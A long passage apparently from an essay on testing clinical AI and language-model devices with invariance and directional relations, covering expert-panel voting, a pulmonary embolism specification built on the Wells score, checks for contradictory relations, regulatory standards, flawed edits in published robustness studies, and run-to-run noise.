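Each relation here requires eight of the ten votes. If eight members vote above zero, the probability must rise. If eight vote exactly zero, it must stay the same, which is an invariance relation. If neither happens but at least eight vote zero or higher, the probability must not fall. The same rules apply in reverse to votes below zero, and any other split leaves the relation unspecified.

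Counting votes works better than averaging them. The average is 0 for both the daughter's lift and the fever, although the panel agreed completely about the lift and had no common view of the fever. A team that used averages would require the device to ignore a fever, which only two of the ten clinicians thought irrelevant.

Script concordance scoring doesn't solve this problem either. For the fever, a student who answers −1 and another who answers +1 both get full credit, because three experts chose each answer. That is fair in an exam on uncertain cases, but in a pass-or-fail test of a device, a rise and a fall would both pass.

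The flight gets a weak relation because half the panel expected it to have no effect. A device that always gives the same output would pass, so a specification can't consist mainly of weak relations.

Before the team settles for a weak relation or none, it should find out why the members disagreed, because different causes call for different responses. *Accuracy of script concordance tests in fourth-year medical students* describes two sources of uncertainty in such cases: missing information and a lack of evidence-based recommendations.

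If the source case lacks information, the members may have imagined different patients. Some may have pictured a man with a fever and green phlegm, who probably has an infection, and others a man with a fever and clear lungs. The team can add the state of his lungs to the case and vote again. If the evidence is missing, a second vote will mostly show which member argues best, and the team should leave the edit unspecified.

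Sometimes the clinicians agree about the medicine but would act differently. *Learning-by-Concordance Approach in Health Professions Education*, a review, notes that many clinical problems have several valid solutions. The specification can then list all the acceptable actions, and the device fails only if it recommends something else. If the disagreement is about policy, such as how many unnecessary scans the hospital will accept to find one more clot, the people responsible for the service should decide, because the panel has no special authority over it.

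Members should vote separately before they discuss, so that junior doctors don't just follow a professor. The team should keep the first votes even if a second round replaces them.

A panel also has to be large enough for its members' agreement to be meaningful. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* notes how much time and how many specialists script concordance requires. *ER-Reason* (2025), a benchmark of emergency cases for language models, used three emergency physicians instead of the usual large panel because of the expertise and work involved.

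Three people can easily agree by chance. If clinicians in general are evenly divided between +1 and −1, three members chosen at random will all give the same answer a quarter of the time. In a panel of ten, at least eight will give the same answer about 11% of the time. A small panel is therefore safer for confirming relations that a guideline or score already supports than for creating new ones.

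### A specification for suspected pulmonary embolism

NICE's recommendations for this condition use the two-level Wells score, which sorts patients into those with a likely and an unlikely embolism. Thrombosis UK's *Suspected PE*, a flow chart of the pathway, gives the points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Signs of a clot in a deep leg vein (at least swelling, and pain when pressed) | 3 |
| Any other diagnosis is less likely than an embolism | 3 |
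| Pulse above 100 | 1.5 |
| More than 3 days of immobility, or surgery in the past 4 weeks | 1.5 |
| Previous clot in a deep vein or a lung | 1.5 |
| Coughing up blood (haemoptysis) | 1 |
| Cancer, if treated in the past 6 months or receiving palliative care | 1 |

A patient with more than 4 points should have an immediate CT scan of the lung arteries. A patient with 4 points or fewer should have a D-dimer test, a blood test for fragments of dissolving clots. The source case is:

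> A 44-year-old man coughed up a little blood this morning. He had a knee operation three weeks ago and has walked every day since. His pulse is 96, his oxygen saturation is 97% on room air, and his temperature and blood pressure are normal. His legs look normal. He has never had a blood clot or cancer. He has not had a D-dimer test. The doctor thinks a chest infection is at least as likely as an embolism.

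The recent operation scores 1.5 and the blood scores 1, so he has 2.5 points and needs a D-dimer test.

In the specification below, the probability stays "the same" if its odds change by a factor of less than 1.1 in either direction, and goes "up" or "down" if they change by a factor of at least 1.2. If the original probability is 20%, anything between about 18.5% and 21.6% counts as "the same", and anything from about 23.1% counts as "up". These limits are illustrative, and a real team would have to justify its own.

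| Edit | Wells score | Next test | Probability | Authority | Harm if the device fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coughed up a little blood" becomes "had slight haemoptysis" | 2.5 | Same | Same | Same facts | Care depends on who wrote the note |
| Pulse 96 becomes 108 | 4.0 | Same | Up | NICE, Wells score | An unnecessary scan, or a warning sign missed |
| Normal legs become a swollen left calf that hurts when pressed along the deep veins | 5.5 | Changes to CT scan | Up, and further than for the pulse | NICE, Wells score, panel | A clot missed or found late |
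| Surgery three weeks ago becomes three months ago | 1.0 | Same | Down | NICE, Wells score | An old operation treated as a recent one, or no test at all |
| "Has walked every day since" becomes "has spent the last four days in bed" | 2.5 | Same | Must not fall | Wells score for the test, panel for the probability | False reassurance |
| Adds a nine-hour flight last week | 2.5 | Same | Must not fall | Wells score for the test, panel for the probability | False reassurance |
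| Normal temperature becomes 38.5 °C | 2.5 | Same | Unspecified | Wells score for the test, panel split | An unnecessary scan, or no test at all |

The pulse edit brings the score to exactly 4.0, which is still in the "unlikely" group because a scan requires more than 4 points. A device that orders a scan at 4 points will fail this row and pass every other one. The relation for cancer depends on which version of the case the tester starts from. One point for cancer treatment two months ago would raise the edited case to 5.0 and lead to a scan, but it would raise the original case only to 3.5, which leads to a D-dimer test.

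The four days in bed add nothing to the score because immobility and recent surgery count as one item, and the operation already meets it. In the version with surgery three months ago, the same four days would raise the score from 1.0 to 2.5.

After the change to the date of surgery, a device that recommends no test would fail. Doctors who have only a low suspicion of embolism can use the PERC rule, eight criteria that BMJ Best Practice sets out. A patient who meets all eight needs no further investigation. This man is under 50, with a pulse below 100 and good oxygen saturation, and his operation is no longer recent. But he has coughed up blood, so he doesn't meet all eight criteria and still needs the D-dimer test. If a second edit also removed the coughing up of blood, recommending no test might be right.

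In a hospital that uses the older three-level version of the score, however, the same edit would change the man's category. Patient.info's *Wells’ criteria for pulmonary embolism (PE)* gives 0 to 1 as the range for low probability, and the edit lowers his score from 2.5 to 1.0. The specification therefore has to name both the score and its version.

The 3 points for a doctor's judgement can change the expected answer in several rows. If the device itself judged an embolism to be the most likely diagnosis, the source case would score 5.5 points and the man would need a scan straight away. The source case therefore includes the doctor's view, and the statement of intended use should require the device to accept it. A swollen, painful calf would probably change the doctor's mind, but a scan would still be the correct test at the new total of 8.5. In the pulse row, the same change of mind would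 raise the total to 7.0 and make a scan correct, so the tester must leave the doctor's view in the text.

The relations in the table cover the next test and the probability but not drug treatment. Under the NICE pathway, patients start an anticoagulant, which stops clots from growing, if the D-dimer result will take more than four hours or a scan isn't available immediately. Two hospitals could correctly treat the same man differently because one has a slower laboratory. A device that recommends drugs needs separate rows that give the waiting times. Severe illness is another exception. Patient.info's *Pulmonary embolism* notes that treatment may then come before any investigation. The normal blood pressure in the source case helps rule out severe illness.

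The guideline gives the correct test for every version, so the tester can also check each answer separately. A device that recommended a scan both before and after the pulse edit would satisfy the relation, since its recommendation didn't change, but both answers would be wrong.

### Checking the list for contradictions

Relations that are sensible individually can be impossible to satisfy together. If a list requires the same output for versions A and B of a case, the same output for B and C, and different outputs for A and C, any device that passes the first two relations will fail the third. The tester would then blame the device for a mistake in the list.

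Suppose a team lets its testers round numbers as people do in conversation, and one test case is a man who has signs of a clot in his leg and has coughed up blood. He has 4.0 points before anyone counts his pulse.

- Version A: his pulse is 99, so he needs a D-dimer test.
- Version B: his pulse is "about 100".
- Version C: his pulse is 101, which gives 5.5 points, so he needs a scan.

The rounding rule requires B to match both A and C, but the guideline requires A and C to differ. The rounding rule is wrong here, because a reader can't tell from "about 100" whether the man gets the 1.5 points. The team can fix this by forbidding rounding near any threshold.

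To find such contradictions, the team can draw a dot for each version of a case and a line between every two versions whose outputs must match. Dots connected by lines, directly or through other dots, form a group that must share one output. The list contains a contradiction if any two versions in the same group must have different outputs. The team can check a few dozen relations this way on paper, but thousands require a short program.

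Relations about order need a similar check for loops. Imagine that three clinicians rank which of three facts should raise the probability of embolism most:

- Clinician 1: previous clot, then cancer, then recent surgery
- Clinician 2: cancer, then recent surgery, then previous clot
- Clinician 3: recent surgery, then previous clot, then cancer

Two of the three clinicians rank a previous clot above cancer, two rank cancer above surgery, and two rank surgery above a previous clot. If the team writes an order relation for each majority, the relations form a loop that no set of probabilities can satisfy, even though each clinician's own ranking is consistent. The team can drop the three relations, or ask the clinicians to rate each fact on a common scale and keep only the differences on which they clearly agree.

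For a probability, matching within a tolerance is weaker than an exact match, and small differences can add up. Take the woman with the hip replacement, whose estimated risk was 0.12, and suppose a tester makes four harmless edits one after another, comparing each version only with the one before:

| Version | Estimate | Change from the version before |
|---|---|---|
| Source case | 0.120 | – |
| "Oxygen saturation" becomes "SpO2" | 0.165 | 0.045 |
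| Two findings change places | 0.210 | 0.045 |
| Temperature in Fahrenheit | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| "Reports feeling tired" becomes "says she feels tired" | 0.300 | 0.045 |

Every step is within the tolerance of 0.05, but the last version reaches the threshold of 0.30 and calls the emergency team to a woman whose condition hasn't changed. In general, if each of n edits moves the output by less than ε, the whole chain can move it by anything up to n × ε:

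- |f(xₙ) − f(x₀)| ≤ |f(x₁) − f(x₀)| + … + |f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)| < n × ε

The remedy is to compare every version with the source case as well as with the version before it. In this example, the second edit would fail because 0.210 is 0.09 above the original estimate. Two versions whose estimates are each within 0.05 of the source estimate can still differ by almost 0.10 if one is higher and the other lower.

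The same arithmetic can expose a contradiction between an invariance relation and a directional one. If A and B must be within 0.05 of each other, and so must B and C, then A and C must be within 0.10 of each other. No model can also satisfy a relation that requires C to be at least 0.12 above A.

Clinicians can quickly show that a list has no contradictions by writing down one set of outputs that satisfies every relation. For the embolism specification, whose tests come from the guideline, probabilities of 12% for the old operation, 20% for the source case, 30% for the faster pulse and 50% for the painful calf meet the directional relations. All the other versions get 20%, the same as the source case. These figures only have to show that a device could pass, so they don't need to be medically accurate.

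The team should also work out what a device that always gives the same output would score. If a device always recommends a D-dimer as the next test, it passes six of the seven rows for that output and fails only the one with the painful calf. A pass rate of 86% on that output would therefore not show that a device uses the input at all. The team can add more edits that should change the recommended test, such as starting with the painful calf and removing it, and should report the results for this kind of edit separately.

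### What regulators and standards ask for

The validation recommendations in the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices do not include a general requirement to test both invariance and directional relations. Nor do the published descriptions of an international report on testing AI and a British standard for healthcare AI.

The FDA draft recommends testing how well a model performs under reasonably foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, with the extent of testing depending on the risk. It also discusses repeated measurements on the same patient and warns that image classifiers can be sensitive to rotation, lighting and random noise. These are reasons to test invariance. The draft comes closest to recommending tests of both invariance and required change in its advice on monitors that follow a patient over time and need regular recalibration. Such a monitor may need one study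 to check that its readings stay stable and another to check that they track real changes.

A device that always gives the same output would still do badly under the draft, which recommends measures such as sensitivity and specificity for diagnostic devices. However, these measures can miss a wrong response to a single finding. The recommendations are also not binding. The FDA still lists the document as a draft that is not for implementation, and its device centre has put the final version on its "B-list" of lower-priority planned publications.

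ISO/IEC (2020), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, treats the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI. It spends about a page on metamorphic testing, one of the techniques it covers. Because the report is a set of guidelines, it can recommend the method but not require it. A more recent ISO/IEC specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI*, contains requirements. According to its summary, testers choose techniques based on the risks of the particular system.

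The British standard, BS 30440, is closer to something a hospital can enforce. *Validation framework for the use of AI in healthcare* (Sujan, Smith-Frazer and colleagues, 2023) describes its 18 criteria, which cover a product from conception to use on patients. Each criterion has clauses that an outside auditor can check, and a product that satisfies them can get a certificate. The overview mentions neither perturbation tests nor a pair of relations.

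They also acknowledge that the standard assumes the supplier knows how its model was designed. Many newer products are built on another company's language model, and their suppliers often don't know this. Such a supplier could comply only by adding its own safeguards and checks around the model, which the standard did not yet cover. A perturbation test could be one of those checks because it needs only the device's inputs and outputs.

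The rules for products based on language models may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. According to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026), the discussion paper asks the public 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. One group of questions is about a "competency-based approach" to evaluating devices before they go on sale.

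A hospital could make its own specification a condition of purchase without waiting for a regulator. BSI's *Validation framework for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) within healthcare* (2023) notes that healthcare organisations can do this with certification. The hospital can show the supplier the relations in advance, since they describe how the device should behave. It should withhold the source cases, or the supplier could train the device to pass the tests on those particular patients.

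## Did the edit change only what it was meant to change?

Every relation in a specification assumes that the edited case differs from the source case only by the stated change. If something else has changed too, a change in the device's output may be correct, and the tester will count a mistake in the edit as a failure of the device.

### How an edit goes wrong

An edit may change a second fact along with the intended one. *Sense and Sensitivity* used GPT-4o to swap each patient's sex, with instructions to exchange male and female words, including "mother" and "father". Suppose a woman's notes say that her mother had a heart attack at 60. Doctors usually treat a parent's heart attack as a warning sign if it came before 65 in a mother or before 55 in a father. After the swap, the patient is a man whose father had a heart attack at 60, so the edit has also removed a warning sign.

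An edit can also change the meaning of a fact without changing its wording. A haemoglobin of 12.5 g/dL is normal for most women but slightly low for a man, so changing the patient from a woman to a man also gives the patient mild anaemia. To keep the result normal, the tester has to change the number as well.

Readers may also infer facts that the text doesn't state. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026), a paper on survey experiments, notes that people who see a different race on a CV may infer a different social class. A language model may make similar inferences, so if its output changes after a race edit, presumed income could be the cause. Stating the patient's income in both versions helps to separate the effect of race from the effect of presumed income.

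Other edits leave a contradiction in the notes. If a tester changes "woman" to "man" for a patient with an ovarian cyst, the patient could be a transgender man, but the notes don't record this, and a device that queries the discrepancy is behaving well. *Sense and Sensitivity* used a keyword list to exclude such cases from its sex edits. The list is cautious enough to exclude any case that mentions "thyroid" or "ultrasound", but it would not catch the haemoglobin example.

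An edit meant to change the correct answer may leave it unchanged. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions by rules that negated a finding, reversed its severity or swapped the patient's age or sex. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and the answer was acetazolamide. A rule replaced "acute" with "chronic", and Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer. Chronic mountain sickness is a different disease, but doctors use acetazolamide for it too. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. A test that required a new answer would have failed a correct device on almost all of these questions.

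Finally, a tester may change the question along with the case. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reused 60 cases from the ChatGPT Health study to test six newer models. The original prompts were written like exam questions and required a letter from A to D as the answer. On the four clear emergencies, the models gave advice that was not urgent enough in 17% of responses. When the same facts came in a patient's own words and the models could answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was only 21% when the patient's message ended by requiring a letter, so most of the rise came from the answer format.

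### Rules, templates and language models

| Method | What it does | What tends to go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Finds a word or number and replaces it | The rest of the case contradicts the new value, or the rule finds nothing to replace |
| Template | Adds a fixed phrase to an unchanged case | The phrase clashes with the case, or stands out |
| Language model | Rewrites the case according to an instruction | It adds, drops or softens facts |

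Rules are predictable, so a tester can work out in advance where they will fail. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* uses a rule that rewrites the first time phrase in a question, and it classes this edit as harmless. The edit is harmless if "three weeks" becomes "21 days", but not if it becomes "three months". A rule also has to find the right value before changing it. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues used a language model to locate vital signs in hospital notes, and they had to correct about 5% of them by hand.

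Some rules have to change two things to keep the case coherent. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage, swaps the patient's first name along with the sex. As a control, it changes only the name, keeping the same sex and racial group, for example from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah". If this changes the output as often as the full swap does, the patient's sex is probably not the cause.

A template leaves every word of the source case in place. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) adds one line to the end of each case, such as "Insurance Status: Uninsured; no coverage for medical services," and compares the result with that for the original case. A change in output could therefore come from the lack of insurance or from the presence of an extra line in a prominent place. Comparing "uninsured" with "insured" in the same position would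 remove this doubt. Another version adds that the patient needs an interpreter at triage. A careful nurse might rate such a patient as more urgent because the history is less reliable, so clinicians would have to decide whether that line belongs in an invariance relation.

Changing tone or voice usually requires a language model, because no simple rule can turn a clinical note into a worried message. But models add details that such text usually contains. In *Same Illness, Different Voice*, models rewrote patients' accounts in clinical language, and 34% of the rewrites of the two most distinctive voices gave an age that the patient had not mentioned. For those voices, 29% and 19% of the rewrites included a vital sign, laboratory value or dose that was not in the account. Stock phrases such as "no known drug allergies" were also common and could be dangerous if invented.

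Telling a model to keep the facts helps but doesn't prevent every unintended change. Fraile Navarro and colleagues forbade their model to add or remove any fact when it put 60 cases into patients' words, but a physician found that eight of the rewrites had changed the content or the urgency. Four had softened the signs of urgency, two had weakened the link in time between symptoms and test results, one had made a relative the narrator, and one had added "I don't have labs". In the study by Alkaeed and colleagues, 239 of 2,000 rewordings failed the check on meaning, a similar rate of about one in eight.

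An error rate of this size can account for most of the failures in a test. Suppose 130 of 1,000 paraphrases change the meaning by accident. The device correctly changes its output for half of these and incorrectly changes it for 5% of the other 870. The flip rate is about 11%, but 65 of the 109 flips result from faulty edits.

### Checking the edits

The easiest check is a text comparison. A program lists every word that differs between the two versions, and the tester confirms that numbers, drug names and negations have changed only where they should. This catches an invented age or a missing drug. It also shows whether the edit happened. A rule that swaps "he" and "she" does nothing to a note that says only "the patient", and a tester who keeps that pair records a pass without having tested the device. Xu and colleagues excluded such cases.

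A text comparison will miss most contradictions, because the edited words conflict with words that haven't changed. Someone has to read the whole case to find them. A physician checked the 60 rewrites without seeing any model's output. For each pair, the physician judged whether the facts and the urgency were the same, whether the text was clinically sound, and whether a patient might plausibly have written it.

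Physicians' time is expensive (*Sense and Sensitivity* paid its American physicians $200 an hour), so teams with thousands of edits check only a sample. If the sample is small, the estimate is rough. For example, if eight of 60 sampled edits are faulty, the share of faulty edits in the full set could be from about 7% to 24%. The team also still has to find the faulty edits outside the sample.

A tester can use language models to check every edit, but should choose the questions carefully. Fraile Navarro and colleagues used two models to sort free-text advice into levels of urgency, then had a physician label 24 difficult examples. The two models agreed on only 13. The physician then reviewed 15 disputed examples, judging separately what the advice said and what it should have said. The physician agreed with at least one model every time about what the advice said, but the physician's view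 of what it should have said fell within the benchmark's accepted range in only six examples. The sample was small and the models were judging advice rather than edits, but it is probably safer to ask a model whether the edited case mentions a drug that the source case doesn't than to ask whether two patients are equally ill.

### When physicians give both versions the same answer

*Sense and Sensitivity* checked its edits by measuring their effect on physicians. It began with 1,954 cases, including posts to a Reddit health forum, messages from invented cancer patients and exam questions. GPT-4o swapped or removed the patient's sex and, in the cancer patients' messages, also made the wording more colourful or more hesitant. The original and edited cases totalled 6,232 scenarios.

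Ten physicians provided 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios. Three physicians read each scenario, and none saw two versions of the same case. They answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether the patient needed a test or referral. The majority answer to the source case counted as correct for all its versions. Five models answered the same questions. On the source cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and individual physicians were right 90.5% of the time.

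An edit might have changed the case enough to justify a new answer, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only the cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the edit. This removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the edit and the question. The table shows how accuracy changed after an edit in the remaining cases, in percentage points, averaged over the four edits.

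| | Average | Manage at home | Come in | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | −3.7 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −4.6 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.2 | −6.0 | −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −6.9 | −16.3 | −15.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −0.7 | −22.5 | −19.5 |

(The paper's main table gives −12.5 for DeepSeek in the "come in" column. Its appendix implies −22.5, which also fits the average.)

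The physicians' accuracy looks steady in this table largely because of how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if most of the physicians who read the edited version agreed with the original answer, so the physicians were almost certain to do well on the cases that remained. Before this selection, their accuracy fell by about five points when the wording became more colourful, both on the forum posts and on the cancer patients' messages. After the selection, the same change in wording raised their accuracy by about one point.

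As an extreme example, suppose the physicians toss coins. On the source cases, each agrees with the majority 75% of the time, because their own votes help decide the majority. On the edited cases, each agrees with the original majority only 50% of the time. If the researchers keep only the cases where the two majorities match, agreement on the edited cases rises to 75%, and the physicians' random votes look perfectly stable.

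The selection didn't depend on the models' answers, so it can't explain their losses in the same way. The comparison with physicians is the weak part. It would be fairer to have one group of physicians choose the cases and use another to measure how much human answers vary.

MedGemma's small loss is no reason to prefer it either. It was right on only 74.2% of the source cases, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored about 84% and lost nothing.

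DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 82–85% to about 61% in the retained cases after each of the four edits. Changing a few pronouns is unlikely to do as much damage as rewriting the patient's message, so something common to all the edited runs may have contributed. The benchmark has no version in which GPT-4o reworded the cases neutrally, which would have helped test this.

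The researchers also acknowledge that an unchanged yes-or-no answer doesn't prove that two texts are clinically equivalent. In one example, a cancer patient reports a week of "difficulty swallowing", and the hesitant version says "some difficulty swallowing", which is milder. The physicians wanted to see the patient and order tests in both versions, but four of the five models stopped recommending a visit or tests after the edit. Those models were wrong, because even the milder symptom needed attention. But the pair supports an invariance relation only for those recommendations. If the device returned a probability of serious disease, a slightly lower figure for the hesitant version might be correct.

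All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the losses say little about current systems.

### A default age of 45

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi's paper on counterfactual fragility, the source of the heparin example, shows what can happen when nobody with clinical training checks the edits. The researchers put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of 150 exam questions, using six combinations of sex and race. They tested six models and compared each answer with the one given without the phrase. The answer differed in 1,097 of the 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

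The program was supposed to keep any age at the start of the question and insert 45 if it found none. The paper acknowledges that this could add a 45-year-old to a question about a newborn. In one example it prints, the program inserted 45 even though the question already gave an age. The edited question opens with "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman" and then describes her symptoms. A text comparison would not have caught this error, because the original words are all intact.

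The woman has double vision when she looks sideways. Without the added phrase, MedGemma 27B's reasoning described her as a young adult. Four of the six phrases changed its answer, and the paper lists the case as a failure of demographic robustness with the clinical facts unchanged. But a doctor who thought the patient was 45 would also have some reason to reconsider.

The paper's example of a model passing the test is also flawed. It is a statistics question about interpreting a study's results and involves no patient, so putting "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" in front of it can't reveal whether race affects how a model treats patients.

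The overall rate of changed answers, 20.3%, is also hard to interpret. The six models' rates in the paper's table average 36.0%. The two figures should match because each model faced the same number of comparisons, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The models also ran at a setting that makes answers vary by chance. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues describe the work as a stress test and warn that it doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex.

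A control edit makes the result of a perturbation test more informative. *Compared to What?* (2026) swapped the patient's sex in 919 exam cases and, separately, paraphrased one sentence in each. The sex swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the paraphrase changed 14.1%. Without the second figure, a reader might have blamed sex bias for changes that mostly reflected the model's instability under small edits.

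### Models that write their own edits

Deb Purkayastha and colleagues also had each model edit the questions itself. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make a target answer correct. The target was the first option other than the model's original answer. The model then answered the edited question. An edit counted as valid if the model's answer changed to the target and the edit was small and plausible.

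Only 228 of 900 attempted edits (25.3%) were valid. The rate was 63.3% for MedGemma 27B and 10.0% for a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. In 57.3% of the invalid attempts, the change was reasonable but the model's answer didn't move to the target. In one of these, GPT-4o mini was supposed to edit the case of a young man with an inflamed bowel so that different biopsy findings would be expected, but it changed the patient to a young woman. Another 26.0% of the invalid attempts changed too much. Most of the rest asserted the target answer without changing the facts.

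*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found a similar pattern outside this exam. When researchers asked leading models for a change that would alter their own prediction, nearly all the changes worked but were much larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, the models usually changed too little to alter the prediction.

The figure of 25.3% probably mixes several kinds of failure. If the answer stays the same, the model may have written a poor edit, or it may have written a good one and then failed to respond to it. If the answer moves to the target, the model may have made the same medical mistake in both the edit and the answer. It may also have been impossible to make some targets correct with a realistic edit. One option in the heparin question was 30 units, which would be right only for a patient weighing 1 kg.

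No clinician reviewed the edits. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of them and MedGemma 27B judged the other 63, although both models were also being tested. A tester should therefore have one party write the edits and another check them, and neither should be the device under test.

### Does an edited case have to be realistic?

Many published tests use inputs that no clinician would type. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (Chang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies of how well language models withstand changes to medical inputs. Two physicians classed a test as plausible if a practising clinician might give the model such a question or task in routine work. They accepted incorrect information because real records contain mistakes. Eleven studies used plausible tests, 19 used implausible ones and three used both.

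Of the 19 studies that failed, 15 did so because they were designed to deceive the model, for example by hiding instructions in an image or asking it to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used inputs that don't occur in clinical work, such as a case with the important words replaced by a placeholder symbol, where a real record would say "not documented". The last was MedPerturb, which failed because it swapped patients' sex. Involving doctors from the relevant specialty did not guarantee realism. Eight of the 19 studies that involved them passed, compared with three of the 14 that didn't.

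Chang and colleagues call the fault in MedPerturb "attribute mutation", a change to something fundamental about the patient. Their example is the instruction "Please swap the gender in the following text", which no clinician would give to a diagnostic tool. They argue that a test so unlike clinical practice is a poor predictor of how the tool will behave on a ward.

In a paired audit, however, that instruction goes only to whoever writes the edits, not to the device under test. The device gets a case about a man and, in a separate run, a case about a woman, and only the tester compares the two. Either could be an ordinary patient. Researchers who study hiring do the same when they vary the race on otherwise identical CVs. An employer who reads one version sees nothing odd, even though no applicant sends both.

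Chang and colleagues' rule would allow a change of sex if the text presented it as a correction to the record. This would make the input more realistic, but it would weaken the test because the input would also mention that someone had entered the wrong sex. That draws attention to the patient's sex and suggests that other entries may be wrong too.

Their objection does apply when one half of the pair could not be a real patient, as with the 45-year-old man who presents with a 25-year-old woman. They also accept that stress tests have a purpose, which is to find the worst a model can do. Realistic tests estimate how the model behaves in normal use, and the review recommends both.

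To check that edited cases are plausible, evaluators can mix them with unedited ones and ask a clinician who doesn't know which are which whether each patient could turn up at the hospital. Unedited cases may fail this check too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that the ChatGPT Health cases are written in the first person but include details few patients would type, such as exact symptom durations and, in half the cases, vital signs and laboratory values with reference ranges. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, physicians reviewed 110 ethical dilemmas written by a language model. They rejected 60, some as contrived, and edited 24 of the 50 they kept.

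## How are failures counted?

A language model can answer the same text differently on two runs, because it chooses each word partly at random. Suppose a triage device returns "urgent" for a certain patient 90% of the time and "routine" the other 10%. If a tester runs her unedited description twice, the two answers differ when the first is "urgent" and the second "routine", or the reverse:

- 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

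A flip rate, the share of outputs that change, means little without the rate for unedited repeats. If a tester reruns the same inputs without editing them, 18% of the outputs might change. If the tester then abbreviates "oxygen saturation" and again gets 18%, the abbreviation may have had no effect.

### Noise in unedited repeats

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this noise in six language models. The researchers gave each model 16 invented cases, from triage to prescribing and paperwork. They repeated every case word for word ten times (six for one model) and recorded six yes-or-no actions, such as admitting the patient. In the main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.7% of the pairs of repeats disagreed. The rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% across the six models, and neither vendor nor model size predicted it.

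The average combines actions with very different rates of disagreement. The main model's answers differed in 2.2% of pairs on moving the patient to intensive care, and in 17.9% on whether to be cautious with controlled drugs. The model was given no definition of caution, so a vague question may explain part of the second figure. Disagreement also varied between patients. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action.

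Testers can reduce the noise by setting a model's "temperature" to 0, which should make it always pick the most probable next word. At this setting, three of four models running on the researchers' own computer gave the same answer on every run, but a model on a commercial server still gave different answers in 2.3% of pairs. Taking the majority answer of five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise. A tester should use these settings only if the hospital will use them too, because otherwise the device tested is different from the one the hospital uses.

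Even with the noise rate in hand, a flip rate is a weak measure of what an edit does. Let p be the probability that the device recommends an action for the source case, and q the probability for the edited case. The expected flip rate is:

- p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = average noise of the two versions + (q − p)²

Suppose an edit doubles a patient's chance of a place in intensive care from 10% to 20%. Repeat runs of the source case flip 18% of the time and repeat runs of the edited case flip 32%, an average of 25%. The expected flip rate between the two versions is 26%, so doubling the chance adds only one percentage point. If the tester measures noise only on the source case, the flip rate after an edit can even be lower than the noise. An edit that lowers the chance from 30% to 10% gives a flip rate of 34%, while repeat runs of the source case flip 42% of the time. It is better to run both versions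 several times and compare how often each leads to intensive care.

Paraphrases, which *Compared to What?* used as the control for sex swaps, are a stricter baseline than unedited repeats. The same paper tested two Llama 3.1 models on four edits and three triage questions, for 24 combinations. In 14 of them, the edit had more effect than repeating the unedited input, but in 12 of those 14 the effect was not clearly larger than that of a paraphrase. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit does, because the amount of rewording can affect the flip rate. In the smaller model, the flip rate for advice on managing at home rose from 6% to 14% as the share of reworded text rose from 5% to 60%.

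Subtracting the noise shows the effect of the edit, but the noise is also a fault. A device that sends a patient with a heart attack home on one run in ten endangers her even if nobody has reworded her notes. The results should therefore report the rate for unedited repeats as a separate finding.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

*A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models* (Shyr, Ren and colleagues, 2025) takes its two main terms from the FDA's draft guidance on AI devices. *Repeatability* is how closely repeated measurements agree under the same conditions, and *reproducibility* is how closely they agree under different conditions specified in advance. Repeated runs on the unedited input measure repeatability, while an invariance test measures a form of reproducibility in which the edit is the changed condition.

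The researchers in this study varied the prompt. They used 518 questions from the American medical licensing exam and 90 real patients with rare diseases. Three models (GPT-4, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-1B) diagnosed every case under five prompts, each asking for a different style of reasoning. The researchers ran each combination 100 times, which produced 912,000 answers.

The framework scores agreement in two ways. For the *semantic* scores, a program converts each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and the score measures how close the lists are. The *internal* scores depend on the model's uncertainty about each next word.

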